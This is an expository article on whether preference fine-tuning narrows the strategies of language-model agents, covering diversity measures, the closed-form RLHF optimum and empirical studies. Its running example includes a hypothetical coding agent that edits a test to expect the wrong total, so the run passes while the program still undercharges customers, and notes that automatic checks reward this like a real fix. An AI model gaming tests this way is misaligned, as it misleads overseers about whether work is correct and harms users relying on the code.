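# Does preference fine-tuning reduce the strategic diversity of language model agents?

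## Preference fine-tuning, strategies and how diversity is measured

Preference fine-tuning is a stage in training language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. People, or AI models standing in for them, compare responses and pick the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more responses like the ones they picked. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) called the central method for fine-tuning the leading models in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Many studies report that models give more uniform answers after such training. Language models now also act, for example by running commands on a computer. It is harder to establish whether the same training leaves them with fewer ways of doing a job, partly because most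 of the available measurements are of text.

### From base model to agent

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities gives the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

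A language model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to a prompt. Eight runs on the same prompt are eight draws from that distribution, so they can give different answers. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps. At each step, the model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the output is added to the text the model continues from. Researchers call the full record of one run a trajectory.

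As an example, a coding agent has to repair a small program that adds up the prices in a shopping basket. One test fails because a loop stops one item early, so for a basket of three items the program returns the price of two. The agent can read files, search the version history, edit code and run the tests.

Pretraining on a very large body of text produces the base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given the failing program, it may produce a repair, a forum reply asking which version of Python the poster has, or another broken program. Its possible outputs vary widely, and much of that variation is of no use to the shop owner.

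Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next in most pipelines. The developer collects example responses and trains the model to imitate them by raising the probability of each one, token by token. If every example transcript opens by reading the faulty function, the model learns to do the same. Where the examples come from can matter a good deal. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studies the openly released Olmo 3 models, one branch of which learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by only two teacher models.

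Preference fine-tuning replaces examples with comparisons. In RLHF, as Casper and colleagues lay it out, developers first sample responses and collect human verdicts on them. A rater might see two transcripts of the basket repair and prefer the one that corrects the loop over the one that undoes an old change. Developers then fit a second network, the reward model, to predict such verdicts as a number r(x, y). Finally they use reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards responses with high predicted reward, usually with a charge for drifting away from a reference model:

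maximise the average of r(x, y), minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the KL penalty, which measures how far the new distribution π has moved from the reference π_ref. The coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. This objective has an exact solution, and one side of the dispute bases its argument on that solution. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of a chosen and a rejected response, widening the gap between their probabilities relative to the reference model.

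Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its reward from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests, rather than from preferences. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) starts from GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm. GRPO samples a group of runs and computes each run's credit by subtracting the group's mean reward from the run's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. When two of eight repairs pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing run gets a credit of about +1.7 and each failing run about −0.6. If one passing run corrected the loop and the other changed the test to expect the wrong total, both get the same +1.7 because the check does not distinguish between them.

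An algorithm's name doesn't reliably show which kind of training a study tested. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies GRPO and PPO, an older algorithm of the same kind, as preference tuning. But both are optimizers that can use either a reward model or an automatic check. Tulu 3's developers, whose models are among those compared in the paper, used automatic checks at the reinforcement learning stage. Pipelines can also combine several kinds of training. Two of the Olmo 3 branches go through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, so comparing the base model with the finished one measures the combined effect of all three stages and gives little evidence about the effect of preferences alone.

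### What counts as a strategy

A strategy is a way of pursuing a goal that differs from other ways in the actions taken, and not only in the wording. For the basket program, an agent has at least four strategies. It can correct the loop, use the version history to find and undo the change that introduced the fault, replace the loop with a library function that sums a list, or edit the test. Strategic diversity is how many different strategies an agent uses over repeated runs of a task, and how evenly it uses them. An agent that uses these four strategies 4, 2, 1 and 1 times over eight runs has more strategic diversity than one that corrects the loop every time.

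Measuring strategic diversity requires deciding which differences between runs count as differences in strategy, such as whether an agent opens the test file before or after the source file. Fu and colleagues leave this decision to the practitioner, who chooses "descriptors", functions that turn a trajectory into a few numbers. In a simulated household, their descriptors record either which types of action the agent takes or which locations it visits. A descriptor for the coding agent might count history searches, source edits and test edits. The difference between two runs is then measured from these numbers, so narrating the same steps at greater length does not increase measured diversity.

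The number of strategies a study counts depends on its rule for telling them apart. For mathematics, *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a written rule that two correct solutions take different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, in how they set up the problem, or in viewpoint, such as coordinates versus classical geometry. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) similarly instructs a language model judge to count an approach as distinct only if its core method is recognizably different, and to ignore changes of wording, formatting or variable names. Such rules are good enough to use, but they leave room for disagreement even in school and competition mathematics, where methods have names. When Lee and colleagues had two people label each of 80 pairs of solutions, the two agreed on 80% of the pairs.

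The definition of strategic diversity combines variety and balance, which other fields treat as separate properties. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, adopt a scheme in which variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the items fill them, and disparity is how different the categories are from each other. Strategic diversity leaves out disparity, but it is still worth examining, since four slightly different corrections of the same loop would all fail if the agent had no permission to edit that file.

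Variety can disappear at four levels, and a loss at one does not imply a loss at the next:

- Wording: one report on the repair mentions "an off-by-one error" and another says that "the loop ends too soon".
- Meaning: one report blames the loop and another blames the test.
- Actions: one run edits the source file and another restores an old version.
- Outcomes: one run leaves a correct program, and another leaves a program that passes its tests and undercharges customers.

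Correcting the loop and calling the library function are different actions with the same outcome, so a study that compares outcomes cannot settle a question about strategies. Shypula and colleagues measure what they call semantic diversity, treating two programs as equivalent if they give identical outputs on every test input. This criterion is clear, but it groups a loop with a recursive function that computes the same thing. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) likewise counts different final answers. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to the level of action by grouping an agent's responses according to the action that the environment executes, regardless of wording.

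Measured diversity also depends on which outputs are compared. Most experiments sample one model many times on one prompt and average the result over prompts. A model can score well on that test and still vary little across prompts, for instance by using the same four repairs for every program, even where a fifth would work better. Another model might use only one repair per program, and so score poorly, but choose a suitable one each time. Ten agents from ten companies, each with a single strategy, cover ten strategies if the companies' training led to different ones, and one if it led to the same one. Sampling only one of these agents, however many times, cannot distinguish the two cases.

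### The measures

The simplest measure divides the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in a set of outputs by the total number of n-grams. The messages "fix the loop" and "fix the test" contain four two-word runs, three of them different, so the score is 0.75. The ratio falls as texts get longer, because long texts repeat common phrases. Karouzos and colleagues therefore use a corrected form, which divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected from T random draws from a vocabulary of size V, which is V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T). With a toy vocabulary of ten items, 3 different items among 4 score 0.87 and 8 among 20 score 0.91, where the plain ratio gives 0.75 and 0.40. The correction assumes that all items are equally likely, which is not true of words, and both versions measure only wording.

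Mean pairwise embedding distance is meant to measure how much texts differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content have vectors pointing in similar directions. The distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Take four outputs that form two unrelated pairs of duplicates. Of the six possible pairs, two have distance 0 and four have distance 1, so the mean is 0.67. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, point out that averages of this kind flatten out. In a large sample spread evenly over m unrelated groups, the average is 1 − 1/m, which is 0.50 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.88 for eight. If a model lost half of its eight groups, its score would fall only from 0.88 to 0.75.

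Su and colleagues tested this measure along with twenty others. They built collections of 10,000 items, changed variety, balance or disparity in five steps while holding the other two fixed, and checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. No measure responded to one component alone. On sentences from Wikipedia, the correlation between mean pairwise distance and the correct order was about half what it was on simulated data. The results also depended on the embedding model. With one model the measure was weak on both variety and balance, while with another it was strong on balance but weak on variety. They advise against using it. Their texts were single sentences, not agent transcripts, but there is no obvious reason why the measure should do better on long transcripts of commands and error messages.

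A contradiction score uses a classifier trained to predict whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of outputs, Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication and average the result over both directions. The score is 1 minus the mean over all pairs. A score of 0 means the outputs imply each other, 1 means they are neutral, and anything higher means they conflict on balance. For example, if one report attributes a fault to the loop and another attributes it to the test, and the classifier gives 0.05 for implication and 0.85 for contradiction in both directions, the score is 1 − (0.05 − 0.85) = 1.8. The classifier was trained on single sentences, so longer texts need makeshift alignment, and the method does not apply to code. Karouzos and colleagues also concede that they cannot tell whether a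 high score reflects a real range of positions or incoherence.

The Vendi score is a more intuitive measure, giving the number of completely different outputs that would be as diverse as the set being measured. Friedman and Dieng define it from a table K of similarities between all n outputs, with 1 for identical and 0 for unrelated. The score is exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of K/n (numbers that describe how the similarity divides into independent directions). For the two unrelated pairs of duplicates, the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the score is exactly 2. If the pairs are half similar to each other, the nonzero eigenvalues become 0.75 and 0.25 and the score drops to 1.75. The score also falls when the outputs are unevenly distributed, so ninety copies of one output and ten of an unrelated one score about 1.4. The Vendi score has better mathematical properties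 than an average distance, but it depends heavily on the similarity function, which the user chooses. Studies of text usually compute similarity from the same embeddings they use for the mean distance. Karouzos and colleagues note that the two measures should then be expected to agree, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Action entropy measures the diversity of an agent's actions rather than its text. It is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of runs in which the agent takes a given action. Eight runs with the same action give 0 bits, eight runs split 4, 2, 1 and 1 give 1.75 bits, and an even split over four actions gives 2 bits. Diversity can also be measured as the chance that two randomly chosen runs differ, which is 0.75 for the 4, 2, 1, 1 split. Many training papers instead report token entropy, which also rises when only the phrasing becomes less predictable. Deciding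 where in a run to measure action entropy is harder. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* drew 32 fresh responses at each of 64 decision points, and at 41 of the points all 32 led to the same action. Agents therefore seem to vary their actions at only a few points, and an average over all steps can hide a real change at those points. The alternative is to compare whole action sequences, as *Rep2Skill* (2026) does by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. This method counts every detour as a difference, even an unnecessary second look at the same file.

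Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) estimates it by drawing n attempts, counting the c correct ones and computing 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 2 successes in 8 attempts, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. Researchers often treat pass@k for large k as a sign of diversity, and *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* does so explicitly. The inference is loose because, for a single problem with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k whatever mixture of strategies produces p. Averaged over a set of problems, the way pass@k changes with k reflects how success is distributed among them. A model that solves every problem half of the time has a pass@1 of 0.5 and a pass@2 of 0.75, while a model that always solves half of the problems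 and never solves the rest has 0.5 for both. Losing a strategy can turn the first model into the second, but other changes can have the same effect.

The most direct measure counts strategies. Lee and colleagues have a language model sort the correct solutions to a problem into approaches and report the expected number of approaches among N correct solutions. Their judge matched the human labels on 85% of pairs. Restricting the count to correct solutions matters because programs can fail in many different ways, so counting failures could give a higher score to a model that fails more often. Shypula and colleagues build the restriction into the score by dividing the number of distinct working programs by the number of samples. Eight samples with five working programs and three distinct behaviours among them score 3/8. Their pairwise version counts a working program and a broken one as different,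 so four identical working programs plus four broken ones score 16/28, or 0.57, despite containing only one working behaviour.

### Two sets of eight runs

Suppose the coding agent runs eight times, and each time it reads the function, corrects the loop and reruns the tests. No two of its closing reports share a two-word phrase. One is a short note, another explains array indexing at length, and another apologizes. Suppose also that any two reports have a cosine similarity of 0.4 and that each report implies all the others.

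Now suppose another version of the agent ends all eight runs with the same sentence, "The failing test passes after my latest fix." In four runs it corrected the loop, in two it restored an old version, in one it called the library function, and in one it edited the test.

| Measure | Eight wordings, one strategy | One wording, four strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Different two-word runs ÷ all two-word runs | 1.00 | 0.13 |
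| Mean pairwise embedding distance | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Contradiction score | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Vendi score of the reports | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Entropy over strategies | 0 bits | 1.75 bits |
| pass@1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

N-grams, embedding distance and the Vendi score wrongly rank the agent with one strategy as more diverse than the agent with four. The contradiction score is correct only for the single-strategy agent. Pass@1 is the same for both, since all sixteen runs pass the test, including the doctored one. Only entropy over strategies is correct for both agents, because somebody has already sorted the runs by strategy. Entropy over raw commands would be less reliable because if the single-strategy agent sometimes ran the tests twice, its command sequences would differ and the score would rise above zero.

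Embedding the entire transcript, including the commands, would help the text measures somewhat. But transcripts of the same task share most of their content, such as the source file, the error message and the test output, so the few lines that distinguish them have little effect on the embedding. Lee and colleagues found this effect in mathematics. In the median problem, 61% of the words overlapped among correct solutions, and where the overlap was high, word-pair and embedding distances became much worse at telling approaches apart. Rewording was as much of a problem. Local changes, such as rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, were enough to push solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches. The standard measures could usually tell a set with one approach from a set with two, but their accuracy dropped sharply when they had to tell two from three,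 or three from four. Text measures would therefore probably detect a total collapse onto one strategy but might miss a partial loss.

### Temperature, length and sample size

Even a good measure of diversity misleads if the two models are sampled under different conditions. The most important setting is temperature, T. At each token, the sampler raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales, which sharpens or flattens the distribution. Suppose one token decides between correcting the loop and searching the history, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become 0.94 and 0.06, and the entropy falls from 0.72 to 0.32 bits without any training. A base model sampled at 1.0 and a tuned one sampled at 0.6 are therefore hardly comparable. For this reason, Karouzos and colleagues sample all their models at 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. That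 choice is defensible, but no single temperature is neutral. Raising the temperature can also produce outputs that look diverse but don't work. In the programming experiments of Shypula and colleagues, the base model looked most diverse by embedding distance, but very few of its programs ran.

Agent runs can differ even at temperature zero. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents on the same task and found that the first differing token always fell within the first 1% of the trajectory. For one model, the median position of that token was 5 at temperature 1.0 and 56 at temperature 0. Each token depends on the earlier ones, so the transcripts continue to diverge from there. Two runs that diverge at token 5 may still carry out the same repair, so early differences in text are not evidence that the runs use different strategies.

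Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) show in *Diverse, not Short* that common measures of text diversity give shorter texts higher scores. They compared two ways of selecting pairs of stories for DPO, both of which treated the more diverse story as the chosen one. Without a limit on length, the chosen stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. When the stories in a pair could differ by at most five words in length, the average gap was about one word. So if tuning makes a model write longer texts, part of a measured loss of diversity can be due to the added length.

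The number of samples has a similar effect. An agent that uses four strategies equally often shows 2.7 of them on average in 4 runs and almost all 4 in 32 runs. Dividing by the number of runs gives 0.68 and 0.13. This distorts comparisons when researchers keep only successful runs, because the tuned model usually has more of them than the base model. Agent runs also end at different times. In the household tasks of *Rep2Skill*, long and failed runs increasingly dominate the later turns. An agent that repairs the basket program in six steps is absent from a comparison at step twenty, where an agent still struggling with the repair can look inventive.

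## The view that the preference objective itself narrows behaviour

One explanation for the uniformity of tuned models is that the RLHF objective has a narrow optimum: a model that solved it exactly would nearly always respond in the same way. If so, better optimizers and larger datasets would not help. The argument is based on a formula for that exact solution, which applies to whole responses, whether they differ in phrasing or in strategy.

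### The exact solution

Written out for one prompt, as a sum over all possible responses y, the RLHF objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

As before, r is the reward, β weights the KL penalty, and π and π_ref are the probabilities under the trained and reference models. The reference model is usually the model after SFT. In a predictable environment, y can stand for an agent's whole run.

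To find the best π, define a new distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this definition for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same derivation and calls the solution an exponential tilt of the reference.

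Z cancels when comparing two responses:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

The final odds are the reference odds multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward gap. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that at β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³.

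### From a small majority to near-certainty

Developers usually fit the rewards to raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers A to B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))). Suppose 60% of raters prefer repair A of the shopping-basket program, which corrects the loop, to repair B, which restores an old version. The fitted reward gap, r(A) − r(B), is then ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405.

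If the reference model uses the two repairs equally often, the optimal odds of A to B are 1.5 to the power 1/β. At β = 1 the odds are 1.5 and A gets 60% of the probability, the same as the share of raters who prefer it. At β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and A gets 98%. The table shows A's optimal probability for other majorities and other values of β.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
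|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% | above 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | above 99.9999% | above 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result for two outcomes. If a share p of raters prefers a response, its optimal probability is proportional to π_ref(y) × p^(1/β). They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so the exponent on p is usually between 10 and 100. In one of their examples, 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical methods and 40% use coordinates. A model near the optimum might try classical methods every time, even on a problem that only coordinates can solve.

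Slocum and colleagues trace the effect to the KL penalty, which combines two terms. The cross-entropy term penalizes responses that are unlikely under the reference model, and the entropy bonus rewards varied responses. The penalty's coefficient, β, multiplies both terms, so a developer who lowers it to give preferences more influence also lowers the reward for variety.

They tested this by giving the two terms separate weights. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on one preference dataset with a DPO-style objective, keeping β at 0.1 and varying only the entropy weight, then sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. Raising the entropy weight increased both the embedding distance between responses and the amount of logical disagreement that a judge model found, although quality eventually fell. Since the preference data stayed the same, this is good evidence that the objective has a large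 influence on how varied a model's text is.

Their experiment with mathematics measured correct answers instead. On hard grade-school problems with 128 attempts each, a model trained with a higher entropy weight beat one trained with ordinary DPO by 10%, and it needed only 84 attempts to match the DPO model's score at 128. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. One would expect this pattern if DPO had made the model stop using methods that only hard problems require, but a count of correct answers can't confirm that.

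Amplifying the majority's preference can improve a model when the disagreement comes from rater error. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in the dataset used for the chat experiments by Slocum and colleagues, who note that much of this disagreement is probably random error. If 60% of raters choose the better repair and the rest are careless, a model that always makes the better repair is an improvement. Losing the minority's choice matters when the minority is right about some cases, or when the two options are equally good and an agent would benefit from having both.

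Developers don't always fix β in advance. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target KL divergence and adjusted β by up to 2% per step to reach it. Such a target limits how far the model moves overall but does little to preserve any single strategy. If the reference model uses a strategy in a share q of its runs, dropping it while keeping everything else in proportion adds only −ln(1 − q) to the divergence, which is 0.69 for a strategy used in half of all runs and 0.05 for one used in 5% of them. At β = 0.1, dropping the 5% strategy adds a penalty of about 0.005 units of reward, compared with the gap of 0.405 produced by the 60/40 split among raters.

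### Strategies with equal rewards

When two strategies earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and the optimum keeps the reference odds between them for any β. Ties are normal in RLVR, where every repair that passes the tests typically gets a reward of 1. Suppose the reference model corrects the loop in 60% of runs, uses the library function in 5% and fails in 35%. With β = 0.1, the optimum corrects the loop in about 92% of runs, uses the library function in about 8% and almost never fails, so the odds between the two successful strategies stay at 12 to 1.

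GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that this kind of training never makes a rare good answer more likely relative to an equally rewarded common one, and lowering β doesn't help. They present this as part of why models collapse, but it is a much weaker result than majority amplification. In the example, the rare strategy becomes more common in absolute terms, rising from 5% to 8%, and the entropy over successful runs does not change. The exact solution removes the failures but is otherwise as narrow as the reference already was. Exact ties in reward are less likely in preference fine-tuning, because a reward model gives each response its own score, and at low β even a slight difference between scores matters.

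A rare strategy can also displace a common one if its reward is higher. GX-Chen and colleagues work through a case with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, where the reference model is 6.7 times as likely to give the lower-reward answer. At the optimum, that answer remains more likely until β falls to about 0.13, where the two are equally likely. At β = 0.05, the higher-reward answer is 22 times as likely as the other. The objective therefore keeps both strategies in regular use only within a limited range of β.

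### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is called reverse KL. It averages over the trained model's own responses, so it only slightly penalises the model for never giving a response that the reference sometimes gives. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference's responses and grows without limit as the trained model's probability for any of them approaches zero. Textbooks therefore call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". Switching to forward KL is an obvious proposal for preserving variety.

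GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction of the penalty does not settle the matter. The textbook contrast comes from fitting a distribution that is too simple for its target, such as a single bell curve for data with two peaks. A language model can represent many peaks, so with either divergence it can in principle match its target, and the important question is whether the target itself has several peaks. With a forward KL penalty, the optimum is

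π*(y) = β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Equal rewards again preserve the reference odds, and a low β again concentrates probability on the highest reward.

The two penalties still differ in degree. In the 60/40 example at β = 0.1, the forward formula gives repair A 89% of the probability, compared with 98% under reverse KL. At β = 0.01, the forward formula leaves repair B with 1.2%, so B would still appear about once in 80 runs. Under reverse KL, B's share would be around 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, too small for it to appear in practice.

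Experiments with RLVR also suggest that the choice of divergence has some effect. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, replaced the usual penalty with others computed on samples from the initial model and improved both pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics and database queries. But *SAGE* (2026) reports improvements in both measures on mathematics while keeping reverse KL and reshaping the reference distribution instead. An objective with a reverse KL penalty can even have an optimum with two peaks. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* constructs one by giving extra reward to outputs that the reference produces too rarely. The combination of reward, reference and β is therefore a more accurate explanation for the narrowing than reverse KL alone.

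### Expected return without a penalty

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, locate the problem in the other half of the objective, the average reward. They consider a model that chooses among outcomes with probabilities p and adjusts its logits, the raw scores behind those probabilities, by following the gradient of average reward. Let aᵢ be the advantage of outcome i, meaning its reward minus the current average. They show that the odds between two outcomes change over training time t according to

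d/dt ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

The update multiplies each outcome's advantage by its current probability, so a common outcome becomes more likely relative to an equally good rare one. Suppose an agent corrects the loop in 50% of runs, uses the library function in 30% and fails in 20%. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.8 and both successful strategies have an advantage of 0.2. Multiplying by the probabilities gives 0.10 for correcting the loop and 0.06 for using the library function, so the odds shift towards correcting the loop even though both repairs earn the same reward. The difference between their updates tends to grow as the gap between their probabilities widens.

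Whether collapse occurs under this objective depends on the rewards and the optimizer, although Sinha and colleagues call it inevitable whatever the exploration strategy or optimization algorithm. If all outcomes earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the probabilities don't change. If some outcomes succeed and the rest fail, the drift slows as failures become rarer, because a failure rate of 2% leaves the successful strategies with an advantage of only 0.02. The equation also assumes ordinary gradient ascent on the logits. With the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, the log odds between two outcomes would change at the rate rᵢ − rⱼ, so the odds between equally rewarded outcomes would stay constant. A KL penalty also changes the objective. Sinha and colleagues accept that it opposes the drift but say that it needs careful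 tuning.

In one of their experiments, an agent moved across a two-dimensional grid and stopped where it chose, and four separate regions offered the same high reward. When trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus to encourage exploration, the agent still put most of its probability on one region. A version that divided each reward by the frequency of its outcome covered all four, and its final distribution was about nine times closer to the target. In four dimensions, it was only 1.4 times closer. The experiment used programmed rewards and measured outcomes, so it is evidence about reinforcement learning in general rather than about preferences specifically.

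### Raters' preference for typical text

Preference data may add a bias of their own. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour typical text, because people find familiar wording easier to process and tend to judge it more kindly. They model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

where r_true is the real quality of the response, the base model's log-probability stands in for typicality, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the closed-form solution gives

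π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so among equally good responses, the bias favours whichever was already most likely under the base model. When γ = 2, for example, reference odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset that rates correctness and overall helpfulness separately. They estimated α using log-probabilities from two large base models and got 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality raised the odds that raters found a response more helpful by 42% to 47%. In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was the more typical one in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model. GPT-4 labelled one of these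 datasets, so AI judges may share the bias.

The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Zhang and colleagues estimated α = 0.57 from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so α has to be divided by the response length. For a response of 200 tokens, this gives a coefficient of about 0.003. With β = 0.1, γ is then 1.03, which turns odds of 4 to 1 into only 4.2 to 1. Using 0.57 without this conversion would give γ = 6.7 and odds of more than 10,000 to 1. The sharpening is stronger for shorter responses and lower values of β. Part of the measured bias may also reflect real quality, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be more predictable.

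*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that collecting more comparisons would not remove a bias that raters share, because even a perfectly estimated reward can carry their preference for conventional responses. It also finds that SFT does not inherently narrow a model's outputs and can leave them too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and dataset.

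The evidence on typicality is indirect for agents, because the raters in these datasets judged written responses, and a run with ordinary prose can contain an unusual sequence of actions. To find out whether raters also favour typical strategies, researchers would have to collect preferences between runs that use different strategies and control for how the agent describes them.

### Evidence from trained models

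The early reference point is an experiment by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained the base model LLaMA 7B to summarize Reddit posts, starting with SFT on about 120,000 posts with summaries. They then fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons and ran RLHF from the SFT model with β = 0.05. For the instruction-following half of the study, they used models that other researchers had trained in a similar way.

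The researchers sampled 16 responses to each of 500 inputs at temperature 1 and measured diversity in three ways: the number of distinct n-grams, corrected for length; embedding distance; and a contradiction score. RLHF substantially reduced the diversity of responses to the same input. When they compared single responses across different inputs, the loss was smaller and appeared on only some measures. However, the RLHF models generalized better than the SFT models to unfamiliar inputs.

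The SFT model is both the starting point for RLHF and the baseline, so the comparison separates the effect of the preference stage from that of the earlier stages. The result agrees with the theory, since at β = 0.05 the closed-form solution turns a 60/40 preference into near-certainty. But all three measures describe text, so the result could be the same if the model had settled on a single approved style of summary.

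*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarizes a similar finding by Liu, in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy built around common misconceptions, each produced answers that all had the same meaning. Some of this agreement is desirable, because many of the questions have one correct answer.

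Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One Fish, Two Fish, but Not the Whole Sea*, measured what they call conceptual diversity, as distinct from variety in wording. They used each model to simulate a population of individuals, and compared how much answers varied between individuals with how much they varied within one. The tasks were to associate words with colours and to judge how similar concepts are. No model was as diverse as people, and preference-tuned models were generally less diverse than counterparts with only instruction tuning. This suggests that the narrowing is not just a matter of style. However, associating a word with a colour takes one step and involves no goal, so the result may not extend to agent tasks such as choosing how to repair a program.

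One result from GX-Chen and colleagues fits the theory less well. They trained a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, against a learned reward model on real user conversations, using two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Average embedding diversity on a set of creative prompts fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, but n-gram diversity rose. The number of functionally distinct answers hardly changed, going from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and to 3.88 with the other (standard errors were about 0.25). The starting model may already have lost most of its variety in earlier training, leaving little for this stage to remove. Still, the experiment shows that optimizing a reward model does not always cause a large drop in the number of different answers.

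### What the optimum leaves possible

One theoretical objection to the whole argument is that every response the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero, because exp(r(y)/β) in the closed-form solution is positive for any finite reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this for a finite set of actions and concludes that KL regularization prevents mode collapse.

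The proof is correct, but the conclusion follows only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. In the 60/40 example at β = 0.1, repair B keeps 1.7% of the probability, so a user would need about 40 runs for an even chance of seeing it. With an 80/20 preference, B appears about once in a million runs. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens up to a chosen total probability and can remove B altogether. In the 60/40 example, B is never drawn if a single token decides between the repairs and the limit is 95%. The reply does show that the optimum does not erase a strategy, which matters for whether further training or a different prompt could bring it back.

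Finite training also departs from the exact solution, and it can make the narrowing worse. If an agent uses a strategy in 2% of its runs and the reinforcement learning algorithm samples eight runs at a time, 85% of the groups contain no example of it. Those groups cannot reinforce the strategy, and its probability tends to fall whenever they make other strategies more likely. Limited preference data cause a different problem. When a pair of responses has only one verdict, the observed preference is 100% to 0%, and the Bradley–Terry model fits it best with an infinite reward gap, which no value of β can offset. In practice, the gaps stay finite because reward models share information across many pairs and developers stop training early. Stopping early can also leave a model more varied than the formula predicts.

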